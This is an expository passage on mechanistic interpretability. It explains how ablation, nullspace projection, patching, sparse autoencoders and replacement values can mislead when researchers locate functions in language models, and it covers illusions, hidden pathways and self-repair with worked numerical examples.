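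In a larger network, each pair of features can overlap much less than in the pentagon, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. It is less certain whether large language models use superposition. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still class it as a hypothesis, and cite work in which neurons became polysemantic even though there were enough neurons for every feature to have its own.

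### Removing a concept as a direction

If a concept is spread over many neurons, an experimenter can try to remove the concept instead of the neurons. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, developed a method for this called *iterative nullspace projection*. For a concept with two values, such as singular and plural, it works as follows:

1. Collect activations with labels for the concept, and train a linear probe on them. The probe has a vector of weights *w* and predicts the label from the weighted sum *w*·*x*, where *x* is the activation.
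2. Project every activation onto the probe's *nullspace*, the set of vectors for which that sum is zero. The new activation is *x*′ = *x* − (*w*·*x* / *w*·*w*) *w*. If *x* = (3, 1) and *w* = (1, 1), then *x*′ = (1, −1). The probe now gets zero on every input and can't tell the two values apart.
3. Train a new probe on the projected activations. If it can still predict the concept, project out its direction too.
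4. Stop when no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common label.

Removing directions repeatedly is necessary because several directions usually carry some information about the concept. Ravfogel and colleagues applied 35 rounds to a set of word vectors to remove gender associations. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-associated from female-associated words fell from 100% to 49.3%. But a small nonlinear network could still tell them apart with 85% accuracy, so some of the information remained, and a model with nonlinear later layers might still be able to use it.

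In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) turned probing into an ablation by removing grammatical information from BERT's final activations and measuring how well the model could still predict hidden words. Millière and Buckner list three criteria that philosophers have proposed for saying that an activation pattern represents something: it carries information about that thing, it influences behaviour in a way relevant to the task, and it can be wrong. Amnesic probing tests the second criterion, which ordinary probing does not.

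Any large enough removal will hurt a model, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. The table gives their results for hidden words. The intact model predicted 57.0% of the words correctly in the data for the first three properties and 57.7% in the data for the others.

| Information removed | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
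|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 820 | 71% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Detailed parts of speech | 675 | 78% | 6.0% | 24.7% |
| Broad parts of speech | 240 | 84% | 33.3% | 54.6% |
| Names of people, places, etc. | 95 | 91% | 48.4% | 56.9% |
| Start of a phrase | 35 | 86% | 56.9% | 57.5% |
| End of a phrase | 52 | 83% | 56.2% | 57.3% |

Probe accuracy did not track how much the model used the information, as phrase starts and names show most clearly. A probe for phrase starts was right 86% of the time, compared with 59% for guessing, yet removing that information lowered the model's accuracy by less than one point. Removing information about names lowered it by more than nine points, although a probe for names barely beat guessing (91% against 86%). The model may still have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers, which this experiment did not alter.

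The row for grammatical relations can't show anything about grammar, because the removal and the random control both destroyed all the information in BERT's activations. The procedure nominally removed 820 directions, but the activations have only 768 dimensions.

### Removing correlated information

A more basic problem is that the procedure stops only when nothing in the activations linearly predicts the concept, so it also removes other information that correlates with the concept. In the earlier example of "The keys to the cabinet", where *n* carried grammatical number and *k* marked the word "keys", suppose the first round removes *n*. Since "keys" is always plural, a second probe can still use *k* to predict number, so the second round removes *k* too. The logit difference falls from 3 to 0, and the experimenter attributes the whole effect of −3 to grammatical number, although removing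 number alone would have given −2.

Removing random directions does not control for this, because it is no more likely to remove *k* than anything else. Elazar and colleagues therefore added a second control, in which they gave the model the correct label for the missing property and retrained its final stage. They took a recovery in performance as evidence that losing the property was enough to explain the damage. For broad parts of speech, accuracy rose to 66.5%, compared with 57.0% for the intact model.

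Despite that recovery, the projection may have removed more than part-of-speech information. The retrained model was told the part of speech of the hidden word, which the intact model had to guess. This extra help could make up for the loss of other information, as Elazar and colleagues partly acknowledge.

Removing fewer directions does less damage to other information. *Shielded Representations* (2023) notes that each projection also shortens the activations, so repeated projections eventually shrink them to zero. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared 35 rounds of the procedure with a single projection along the line between two groups' averages. The single projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well and changed the relations between other words less. Like the repeated procedure, it cannot separate number from a correlated property,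 but it has no later rounds that could remove more correlated properties.

### The subspace illusion

Researchers can also skip the probe and search for a direction that changes the output when they patch it. This search can find a direction that the model does not normally use, which *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) calls an interpretability illusion.

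Patching along a direction changes only part of an activation. Let *a* and *b* be the activations on two prompts, and let *v* be a direction of length 1. The patched activation is

*b* + (*v*·*a* − *v*·*b*) *v*.

Suppose the activation has two coordinates. The first differs between the two prompts, but no later part of the model uses it, so it is called *disconnected*. The second can change the output but is zero on both prompts, so it is called *dormant*. Let the activations on the two prompts be *a* = (1, 0) and *b* = (−1, 0), and let the output equal the second coordinate. The misleading direction, *v* = (1, 1)/√2, weights both coordinates equally.

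| Operation on *b* | Activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Replace the whole activation with *a* | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Patch along *v* | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Project out *v* | (−0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |

Replacing the whole activation doesn't change the output, because the prompts differ only in the disconnected coordinate. Patching along *v* does change the output, because it converts that difference into activity in the dormant coordinate. The intervention causes the change, but through a route that was inactive on both prompts. Ablating *v* by projection has the same problem.

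Makelov and colleagues found a case of this illusion in GPT-2 Small on the indirect object identification task. Patching a single direction inside one MLP block made the model behave as if the names had swapped positions, even though earlier work had found that the block contributed almost nothing to the task. MLP blocks are especially prone to the illusion because they have many more neurons than outputs. Each block in GPT-2 Small turns 3,072 neuron activations into 768 output numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activations have no effect on the block's output.

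Alternatively, the block may contain two real representations of position whose effects normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues consider this possible but unlikely, because the same would have to be true of nearly every MLP block between two components that communicate about a feature. Experimenters should suspect a dormant route when patching the direction has a large effect but patching the whole component has none. The illusion can be avoided. In the residual stream, the same team found a direction for name position that further experiments supported.

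### Features from sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder tries to find the network's features without labels for any concept. It has an encoder, which turns an activation *h* into a long list of numbers *z*, and a decoder, which uses the list to rebuild the activation. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalizes the total size of the numbers in *z*, so most of them are zero for any given input. The result is an approximate decomposition,

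*h* = *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*d*ₘ + *e*,

where each *d* is a learned direction, each *z* is the strength of that feature, and *e* is whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. To ablate feature *i*, an experimenter sets *z*ᵢ to zero and keeps the rest, including *e*.

This differs from projecting out the direction *d*ᵢ. Suppose only feature 3 of the pentagon is active. Projecting out the direction of feature 1 removes about 65% of the activation's squared length, even though feature 1 is absent. An autoencoder that had recovered all five directions would assign feature 1 a strength of zero, so ablating feature 1 would change nothing.

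Real autoencoders leave some of the variation in activations unexplained. In the ones that Li and Subramani used for Gemma 2 2B, the unexplained share ranged from 6% in the first layer to 53% in layer 22. Information in the unexplained part remains even if the experimenter ablates every feature.

### The same tasks in coarse and fine units

Li and Subramani compared different units directly. They studied five models with up to 4 billion parameters: two versions of Gemma 2 2B, two of Llama 3.2 3B, and Qwen3 4B. The six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification, a multiple-choice task about the colours of objects, and two sets of school science questions, one easy and one hard.

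For each task, Li and Subramani used 1,000 examples to find a circuit. They used two automated methods, EAP-IG and RelP, to estimate how much each part contributed to the correct answer. They kept the top 10% of parts for each example, and the task's circuit was the set of parts kept in at least half of the examples. They did this once with heads and MLP blocks as the parts, and once with individual MLP neurons. They then set each circuit to zero and tested the models on 200 new examples.

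They used three measures:

- *Reuse* is the average share of an example's top parts that belong to the task's circuit.
- *Necessity* is the extra accuracy lost by removing the circuit instead of a random set of parts of the same size and mix of types, divided by the intact model's accuracy.
- The *specificity gap* is the accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is removed, minus the average it loses when the other five tasks' circuits are removed.

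If the score on addition falls by 80 points when its own circuit is removed, and by an average of 79 points when each of the other circuits is removed instead, the specificity gap is 1 point. Each cell in the table gives the figure for EAP-IG first, then the figure for RelP.

| Measure | Heads and MLP blocks | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse (median) | 88.6% / 78.4% | 3.9% / 4.5% |
| Necessity (mean) | 0.56 / 0.11 | 0.49 / 0.50 |
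| Specificity gap (mean) | 0.7 / 5.4 points | 29.4 / 26.8 points |

Circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks recur from one example to the next, but removing a task's own circuit hurts performance on that task only slightly more than removing another task's circuit. Circuits of individual neurons are much more specific to their tasks, but most of the neurons that matter on one example do not matter on the next. Li and Subramani found the same pattern when they replaced activations with averages instead of zeros.

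The size of the units explains much of the result. On addition problems, the top 10% of parts ranked by EAP-IG included an average of 23.7 of the 26 MLP blocks in Gemma 2 2B, and all 28 in Llama 3.2 3B. Zeroing nearly every MLP block would probably ruin any task, so a small specificity gap is unsurprising. Having so many MLP blocks in the circuit also weakens the random control, because few or none are left for a set drawn from outside it. RelP's circuits contained fewer MLP blocks and still showed only a small gap, but removing them did not do much more damage than removing random parts.

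Removing parts that belonged to one task's circuit but not to another's usually hurt other tasks at least as much as the circuit's own task. The exception was addition, where removing the exclusive parts reduced accuracy by 95%, compared with 25% on the other tasks. Li and Subramani suggest that the shared parts may do general work that many tasks depend on. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 parts belonged to all six circuits, and 14 of them were MLP blocks.

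Sparse autoencoder features lacked the high reuse of heads and MLP blocks. In Gemma 2 2B, average reuse was 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons, while for heads and MLP blocks it was at least 91% on every task. Features were about as specific as neurons, though their circuits were roughly a tenth of the size. On indirect object identification, removing the 256 features shared across examples left accuracy at 100%. Removing each example's own top features instead made the correct name more than 100,000 times less probable. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary from sentence to sentence.

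### Whether any division is privileged

The architecture favours some divisions over others. In an MLP block, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so training may align features with neurons. Elhage and colleagues say that the neurons therefore form a *privileged basis*. The residual stream lacks one. An engineer could mix its coordinates with an invertible matrix and adjust the surrounding weights to undo the mixing, without changing the model's outputs. Zeroing the first coordinate would then remove something different, so the effect of ablating a single residual-stream coordinate depends on an arbitrary choice of axes.

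A privileged basis is a reason to try removing neurons, but it doesn't guarantee that each neuron has one meaning. Learned features are often easier to interpret, but they depend on a second network, an autoencoder, and on how it was trained. A larger autoencoder may split one feature into several. Elhage and colleagues could not settle on a definition of a feature. One candidate, "any property humans can understand", seemed too narrow because a model might use a property that no human has yet recognized.

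No way of dividing a network into parts is best for every question, so a report of an ablation result is incomplete without the kind of part removed. In Li and Subramani's experiments, removing the heads and MLP blocks that recur across indirect object identification sentences generally did more harm than removing random ones, while removing the recurring neurons did no harm. From the neuron result alone, a researcher could conclude that the task has no mechanism common to its sentences. The recurring heads and MLP blocks may also be used in many other tasks, so a researcher who tested only those could mistake them for a mechanism specific to this one.

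## What replaces the removed part

An experimenter who removes part of a model must choose what to put in its place. Later layers compute their outputs from earlier ones, so they still need a value in place of the removed part's activation. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) points out that a transformer has no null value, a number that represents the absence of a component's output.

Attention heads and MLP blocks add their outputs to the residual stream. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) use this fact to shrink models in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*. Setting a head's output to zero is equivalent to deleting the head, and setting it to an average is equivalent to replacing the head with a constant vector. But the later layers learned to work with a residual stream that included the head's output. If that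 output is always close to 10, a 0 is as unusual for those layers as a 20.

### The standard replacements

Let *a*(*x*) be the component's normal activation on input *x*, and let *f*(*x*, *c*) be the model's output on *x* when an experimenter sets that activation to *c*. The intact model's output is *f*(*x*, *a*(*x*)). The methods below differ only in the value they use for *c*. Many of them come from research on removing input features, which also requires choosing a replacement value.

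| Method | Ablated output | Replacement value |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | *f*(*x*, 0) | Zero |
| Mean ablation | *f*(*x*, *m*) | *m*, the component's average activation over a set of inputs |
| Resample ablation | *f*(*x*, *a*(*x*′)) | Its activation on *x*′, an input drawn at random from the set |
| Counterfactual ablation | *f*(*x*, *a*(π(*x*))) | Its activation on π(*x*), a version of *x* edited to remove what the task depends on |
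| Noise ablation | *f*(*x*, *a*(*x*) + *ε*) | Its normal activation plus random noise *ε* |
| Optimal ablation | *f*(*x*, *c*ₒ) | *c*ₒ, the constant that does the least damage on average |

For the sentence about Mary and John, resample ablation replaces the head's output with its output on any other sentence in the task. Counterfactual ablation keeps the sentence but changes the names, as in "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to", where no name appears twice. Wang and colleagues replaced the head's output with its average over edited sentences of this kind.

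Counterfactual ablation is popular because the replacement fits the rest of the sentence, but researchers have to design the edit for each task. For prompts such as "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18", they change the first year to one ending in 01, so that all numerical endings are equally valid. Li and Janson note that some tasks may have no suitable edit.

Li and Janson call an ablation *total* if the replacement value is statistically independent of the input, as in zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation. Counterfactual and noise ablation are only *partial*. Counterfactual ablation takes the replacement value from an edited sentence that still shares most of its words with the original. Noise ablation adds noise to the original activation, and the amount of noise determines how much information survives.

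### A component with two values

Suppose a component's activation *a* is 9 on half the inputs and 11 on the other half, and the model's output is *b* + (*a* − 10), where *b* comes from the rest of the network. The table shows how much each replacement for *a* changes the output.

| Replacement | Change when *a* = 9 | Change when *a* = 11 | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | −9 | −11 | 101 |
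| Resample | 0 or +2 | 0 or −2 | 2 |
| Mean (10) | +1 | −1 | 1 |

All three replacements delete the same information, because the new value doesn't depend on whether the component would have output 9 or 11. But the measured damage differs between them by a factor of about a hundred.

For any constant *c*, the mean squared change is 1 + (*c* − 10)². The 1 is the variance of the component's activation, which remains because a constant can't match *a* both when it is 9 and when it is 11. The other term grows as *c* moves away from the mean of 10, and reaches 100 when *c* is zero. Resampling uses only the component's usual values and gives the same average output as mean ablation, but its random variation doubles the mean squared change from 1 to 2.

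Mean ablation does worse if the output is *b* + (*a* − 10)² instead. Activations of 9 and 11 then both contribute 1, so the output doesn't depend on which one occurred. Resampling correctly shows no damage. Mean ablation inserts 10, a value the component never takes, and lowers every output by 1.

### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can harm performance. *Deletion* removes information that the component supplied about the input, while *spoofing* inserts misleading information. Spoofing may make the model treat the input as a different one, or it may conflict with information from other components and push later activations into states that never occurred in training.

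Replacing a component's activation can mislead a model as well as remove information. For example, a classifier might have two possible inputs and rely on a single component to tell them apart. The intact model always gives the correct label a probability of 1. If it only lost the component's information, it should give each label a probability of 0.5. The KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, would then be log 2, or about 0.69. But if an experimenter inserts the component's activation from the other input, the model gives the correct label a probability of 0, and the divergence is infinite.

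In the first version of the two-value example, deletion causes 1 unit of damage whatever the replacement. Spoofing adds another 100 units under zero ablation and another 1 unit under resampling.

### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson want to know how well the model could have done on a task without the component. If two replacements both carry no information about the input but one does more damage, the loss of information cannot explain the difference. They therefore propose replacing the component's output with the constant that does the least damage.

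Let *g*(*c*) be the average KL divergence between the ablated output *f*(*x*, *c*) and the intact output, taken over the task's inputs. Li and Janson call this average the *ablation loss gap*. Unlike the ablation effect as defined earlier, it is positive when the removal does harm. Optimal ablation uses the constant *c*ₒ that makes *g*(*c*) as small as possible. They prove that no total ablation can have a smaller gap:

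1. Take any method that draws its replacement value independently of the input. Zero and mean ablation are special cases in which every draw gives the same value.
2. Because the draw is independent of the input, the average loss over the cases where the value is *c* is simply *g*(*c*).
3. The method's overall gap is therefore an average of *g*(*c*) over the values it draws.
4. No *g*(*c*) is smaller than *g*(*c*ₒ), so their average cannot be smaller either.

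Step 2 fails for counterfactual and noise ablation because their replacement values depend on the input. These methods can therefore do less damage than the best constant. The proof also works for loss measures other than KL divergence. When the loss is squared error and the output depends linearly on the component, as in the first version of the two-value example, the optimal constant is the mean.

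No formula gives the optimal constant for a real network, so Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust the value by gradient descent. This may stop short of the true minimum, in which case the gap they report is too large.

They tested the method on all 156 attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 Small, using the indirect object identification task. The middle column of the table gives the median ratio of a component's optimal gap to its gap under another method. The last column shows how closely each method's ranking of the components matches the ranking from counterfactual ablation.

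| Method | Optimal gap as a share of this method's gap | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, about 89% of the damage from zero ablation came from the choice of zero rather than the loss of information. The median counts all components equally, so the share could be different for the most important heads. The correlations show that the choice of replacement also changes which components look important. They are weaker evidence that optimal ablation ranks components correctly, because counterfactual ablation, the standard of comparison, leaves some information about the input in place.

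The replacement can also change where a fact seems to be stored. In *causal tracing*, researchers corrupt the subject of a prompt about a fact, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, usually by adding noise. They then restore one part of the network at a time and measure how much of the correct answer's lost probability returns. In GPT-2 XL, Li and Janson replaced the noise with a constant tuned to make this recovery as large as possible. Restoring five neighbouring attention layers at the last token recovered up to 42.6% of the lost probability with the constant, compared with at most 20.2% with noise. But for groups centred on layers 15 to 23, average recovery was only 1.7% with the constant, compared with 7.0% with noise. The tuning may explain the higher peak but not the lower average in the middle layers.

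### Whether least damage is the right standard

Optimal ablation measures the value of a component's information about the input, but a component can also matter by producing the same output every time. Suppose a component's output *a* is 10 on every input, and the model's output is *b* + (*a* − 10). The optimal constant is then 10 and the gap is zero, while zero ablation lowers every output by 10. By Li and Janson's standard, the component is unimportant because a constant could replace it, but deleting it without adding that constant would still break the model.

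Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) argue in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that the right replacement depends on the question. They note that mean and resample ablation delete only information that varies across the chosen inputs. In indirect object identification, for example, the next word is always a name. Replacing a component's output with its average over these sentences preserves any signal that a name comes next, while replacing it with zero removes that signal. They therefore recommend zero ablation for finding the parts that make the model predict a name, and mean ablation for finding the parts that select the right name.

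Miller and colleagues support this view with a tiny transformer whose mechanism is known because a program set its weights without training. At each position in a string, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One attention head gets only the characters' positions from its direct connection to the input, and these are the same for every string. Resampling that connection therefore changes nothing, but zeroing it removes information the model needs. Conmy and colleagues (2023) had counted the connection as part of the correct circuit, and three automated methods based on resampling failed to recover that circuit fully. When Miller and colleagues judged the methods against the connections that matter under resampling, all three recovered them perfectly.

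Counterfactual edits raise the same issue. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) note in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that locate mechanisms in language models, that the edited input largely defines the task. If the edit replaces a name with a random one, the experiment tests whether the model prefers the correct name to the random one, not simply whether it can produce the correct name. They therefore specify the edited version of every input in the benchmark in advance.

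These views conflict less than they seem to. Li and Janson's proof identifies the best constant for measuring how much the component's information about the input matters on this task. Zero ablation's score of 101 in the two-value example is a bad measure of that, and Miller and colleagues' argument doesn't change this. But the proof can't show that this is what a researcher should measure. Someone who wants to know what happens if a head is deleted outright should use zero.

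The choice of replacement matters more in some experiments than in others. Oskin removed the components that seemed to carry a prediction in a model with GPT-2 Small's architecture. Replacing them with zeros changed the predicted token in 81% of cases, compared with 74% for averages and 75% for resampled values. The methods disagreed far more when Oskin kept only those components and replaced all the others.

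*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares zeros with averages as replacement values in several language models. For each grammatical rule, the experiment replaced the activations of 1% of units, chosen for their link to the rule, and measured the drop in accuracy. The drops under the two replacements correlated at 0.988 to 0.999 in most models, including Llama and Mistral, but at only 0.541 in GPT-2. The average covered all units in all layers, so positive and negative activations could cancel. In the models with high correlations, this average was almost exactly zero, so the two methods inserted nearly the same number. GPT-2's averages were often well away from zero. Much of the research on ablation uses GPT-2, so those results may be unusually sensitive to the choice of replacement.

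### Off-distribution activations

An argument for resample and counterfactual ablation is that they use only values that the component produces on some input, but the combination of that value with the activations of other components may never occur naturally. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove this for simple cases in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose that the natural activations for a class fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), which are both on the disc's edge, gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc at about 1.41 from the origin. Every shape except a box whose sides line up with the coordinate axes contains some pair of points that causes this problem.

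Grant and colleagues also examined three kinds of intervention in trained models, including replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions and patching. All three produced activations that differed more from natural samples than natural samples differed from each other.

Li and Janson point out that almost any neuron's value can be inferred from the others in its layer, so nearly every ablation creates an off-distribution combination of values. Some of these combinations are harmless because they don't affect later computation. Conversely, a patch that makes one sentence look exactly like another can be on-distribution and still mislead the model.

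One solution is to train the model with *dropout*, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero so that later layers learn to handle zeros. Li and Janson object that this produces a different model from the one the researcher wanted to study. Dropout also trains the model to spread the same computation over many components, which makes it harder to isolate what any one of them does.

### Hidden pathways

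Grant and colleagues call an off-distribution change harmless if it does not affect the later computation and the researcher's claim is only about the result of that computation. Dangerous changes activate a *hidden pathway*, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs of the relevant kind but affects the output after the intervention. In their example, a small network assigns an input to class A if the sum of three units is positive. The experimenter takes an activation from class B and adds the difference between the two classes' average activations.

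| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, first case | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, second case | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, either case | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, first case, after the shift | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The network now answers "class A", as the experimenter predicted, but only because of unit 3, which is never active on natural inputs from either class. The network does not use this route on natural inputs, so the result is misleading as evidence about how it recognizes class A. The subspace illusion that Makelov and colleagues described works in much the same way.

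A change can also seem harmless on the inputs tested but alter the output on others. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a third class, C, and a signal from the context. Normally, the signal cannot produce the answer "class C" while it is below 1, but after the shift, anything above 0.75 is enough. An experimenter who tested only signals below 0.75 would not notice the difference.

Grant and colleagues had no general way to tell harmful changes from harmless ones. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) made the problem testable by planting hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models' normal answers did not change. Liu and Chen then patched activations to change a verb's number or a pronoun's gender. If a patch produced the intended answer, they switched off the planted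 pathways to see whether the answer depended on them.

Distance from natural activations at the patch site, the obvious warning sign, did not identify misleading patches. Liu and Chen scored each measure by the probability that it ranked a patch that succeeded through a planted pathway above one that succeeded genuinely, so guessing scores 0.5. On the pronoun task, distance from the nearest natural activations scored between 0.21 and 0.46, so the misleading patches tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine ones.

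Liu and Chen got better results by examining neurons later in the network. They limited these neurons to the ranges seen on natural inputs with the same answer, then measured how much of the model's preference for that answer disappeared. This test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when a pathway pushed individual neurons outside their normal ranges. On the three larger models, it scored 0.39 to 0.70 when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual. A refined version helped in most of these cases.

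Without planted pathways, the same test flagged at most 0.8% of successful patches in GPT-2 and Pythia, another family of language models. In Qwen2.5-7B, it flagged about 30% of the successes on verb number when Liu and Chen searched for a direction to patch but excluded the directions most likely to carry number. Ordinary patches may therefore rarely use hidden pathways of the kind this test can detect, while a search for a patch that works may find them more often. In the models with planted pathways that the test could detect, 81% to 100% of the successes from learned patches on the pronoun task depended mainly on those pathways.

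That result is a reason for caution about optimal ablation, which also searches for a value that produces a desired output, although Liu and Chen did not test it. Li and Janson acknowledge that their method may bring in mechanisms that the model did not previously use for the task. If it does, the measured gap will be too small, and the component will look less important than it is. Li and Janson think this is unlikely for complex tasks, because a model would waste capacity by maintaining many spare mechanisms.

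## How the rest of the network responds to a removal

When an experimenter removes a component, later components respond to the altered residual stream, and their response can offset most of the damage. Wang and colleagues found this in GPT-2 Small when they disabled the three main *name mover heads*, which raise the logit of the correct name. The logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads that had contributed little now raised the correct name's logit much more. The researchers called these *backup name mover heads*. Two heads that normally lower that logit also lowered it less, and one of them, head 10.7, began to raise it.

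A small ablation effect is therefore weak evidence that a part plays a small role. At least three arrangements can produce one.

### Duplicates, backups and opposing parts

Let A and B be two components, and let the output be the score for the correct answer.

- With *duplicates*, A and B each supply 4, and a later component caps the total at 4.
- With a *backup*, A supplies 4, while B supplies nothing if A is working and 4 if A is missing.
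- With an *opposing part*, A supplies 4 and B subtracts half of whatever A supplies.

| Arrangement | Intact | Without A | Without B | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicates | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Backup | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Opposing part | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

When A adds 4 to the score and B opposes it by subtracting 2, the score is 2. Removing A lowers the score to 0, a loss of 2 rather than 4, because B then has nothing to subtract. B follows the same rule before and after the removal, so the network has not repaired any of the damage, although an experimenter might conclude from the smaller loss that it made up for half.

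Duplicates and backups give identical rows, so an experimenter cannot tell them apart even by removing both parts. The experimenter has to look at B's output in the intact network, which is 4 for a duplicate and 0 for a backup.

Philosophers of causation call these two cases *overdetermination* and *preemption*, and *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applies both to neural networks. In overdetermination, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock is enough to break it. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, and it would have broken without Billy's. If a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened, neither throw caused the bottle to break. In preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it if hers had missed. The philosopher David Lewis, who developed the counterfactual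 theory of causation, accepted that an event is a cause if the effect would not have happened without it, but that it can also be a cause when the effect would have happened anyway.

Mueller treats backup heads as a case of preemption, and expects experiments that ablate one component at a time to find the main component and miss the backup. That is true only if the backup is partial. Suppose component A contributes 4 to the output, and its backup B contributes only when A is removed. If B then contributes 3, removing A lowers the output by 1, so A is detectable but looks a quarter as important as it is. If B contributes the full 4, removing A doesn't change the output, and the experiment misses both components.

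In 2024, Mueller knew of no confirmed case of simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When components have similar effects, those effects usually add up, so removing any one component has some effect. But a partial cap can shrink that effect below the threshold that many studies use to decide which components to keep. Mueller recommends activating components on inputs where they are normally inactive, as well as ablating them where they are active. On an input where both duplicates are inactive, activating either one raises the score to 4. Another remedy is the Shapley value, which averages a component's effect over many combinations of other removals.

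Mueller also warns that the first event in a chain of causes may not cause the last. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but did not survive because of the boulder. Similarly, removing A may change B, and changing B may change the output, yet removing A may leave the output unchanged.

Compensation also occurs outside language models. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, studied image classifiers that combine attention blocks with Mamba blocks. Removing one block lowered accuracy by an average of 0.11 to 0.34 percentage points, depending on the model's size. Removing all the blocks of one type lowered it by 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of their separate effects. Random disturbances of the same size in the same blocks compounded much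 less, so the large drop came mostly from losing what the blocks had computed. The experiment does not show whether the blocks were duplicates or backups.

Geneticists face the same problem when they disable, or knock out, a gene to learn what it does, because the animal often develops normally. Sometimes another gene, such as a duplicate, was already doing the same job. In other cases, cells increase the activity of a related gene once the first is missing, which is closer to a backup. But cells can adjust throughout an animal's development, whereas a trained network's weights stay fixed during an ablation, so any compensation has to come from the same weights acting on different inputs.

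### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues compared two measures of a layer's importance in a 7-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. A layer's *direct effect* is what its output adds to the logit of the model's top token, with all other components held fixed. Its *total effect* is the change in that logit when the layer is ablated and later components can change in response. They used 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and ablated each layer by replacing its output with its output on other prompts.

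McGrath and colleagues found that in most layers, the total effect of an ablation was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, because removing a layer should also disrupt the layers that use its output. In one example, after they ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 raised the top token's logit much more than before. They named this the *Hydra effect*, after the monster that grows new heads. They also found that late MLP blocks often lower the top token's logit, which they called *erasure*, but lower it less after an ablation. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

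McGrath and colleagues distinguish these two responses with a toy formula, *y* = *x* + *f*, where *x* equals some input *u* in the intact network. In erasure, which corresponds to an opposing part, *f* is always −*x*, so *y* is always 0. In self-repair in the strict sense, which corresponds to a backup, *f* is 0 as long as *x* equals *u* and becomes *u* if an experimenter sets *x* to 0, so *y* is always *u*. The opposing part in the earlier example is a half-strength version of erasure. The 70% figure combines both responses, so it overstates how much of the loss backups made up for.

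Wang and colleagues suspected that training with dropout produces backups. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the only cause. McGrath and colleagues suggested that training may occasionally break components by accident, which would favour networks that can cope with the loss, but they did not test this.

*Copy Suppression* (2023) traced part of the response in GPT-2 Small to heads 10.7 and 11.10, which lower the correct name's logit. These heads normally pay more attention to the correct name than to the other name. The experiment replaced only their input from the name mover heads with activations from sentences in which no name repeats. The difference in attention then fell almost to zero (0.08 for head 10.7 and 0.0006 for head 11.10). Their opposition therefore depends on the signal from the name movers, just as B's opposition depends on A's signal.

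### Self-repair on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same behaviour outside narrow tasks. They ablated individual attention heads in several families of models, mostly on a million tokens of ordinary training text. They defined self-repair as

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect.

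If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. By this definition, the opposing part also produces self-repair, equal to −2 − (−4) = 2. Rushing and Nanda give a similar example, in which a later component subtracts 0.7 of what an earlier one adds, and call the response *anti-erasure*. So in their usage, "self-repair" does not imply that any component did more in response to the damage.

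Rushing and Nanda found self-repair for many heads in later layers, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens it exceeded the head's direct effect, so removing a helpful head raised the correct token's logit. They concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single, clear mechanism, and identified two mechanisms that contribute to it.

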